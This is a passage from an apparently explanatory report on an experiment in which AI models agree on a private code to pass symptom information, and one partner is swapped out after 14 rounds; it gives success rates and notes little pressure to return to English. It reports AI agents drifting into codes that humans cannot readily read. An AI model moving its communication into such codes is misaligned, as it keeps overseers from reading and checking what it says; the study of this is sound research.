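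After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the model that saw the symptoms. The newcomer could read up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, and some sent messages such as "P7?" to ask about unfamiliar terms. After the replacement, the share of successful rounds rose from 84.8% to 97.0% with one code but fell from 93.9% to 54.5% with another. A partner that learns a code this easily puts little pressure on the others to return to English, much as fast-learning listeners put little pressure on speakers to change their codes in the earlier games.
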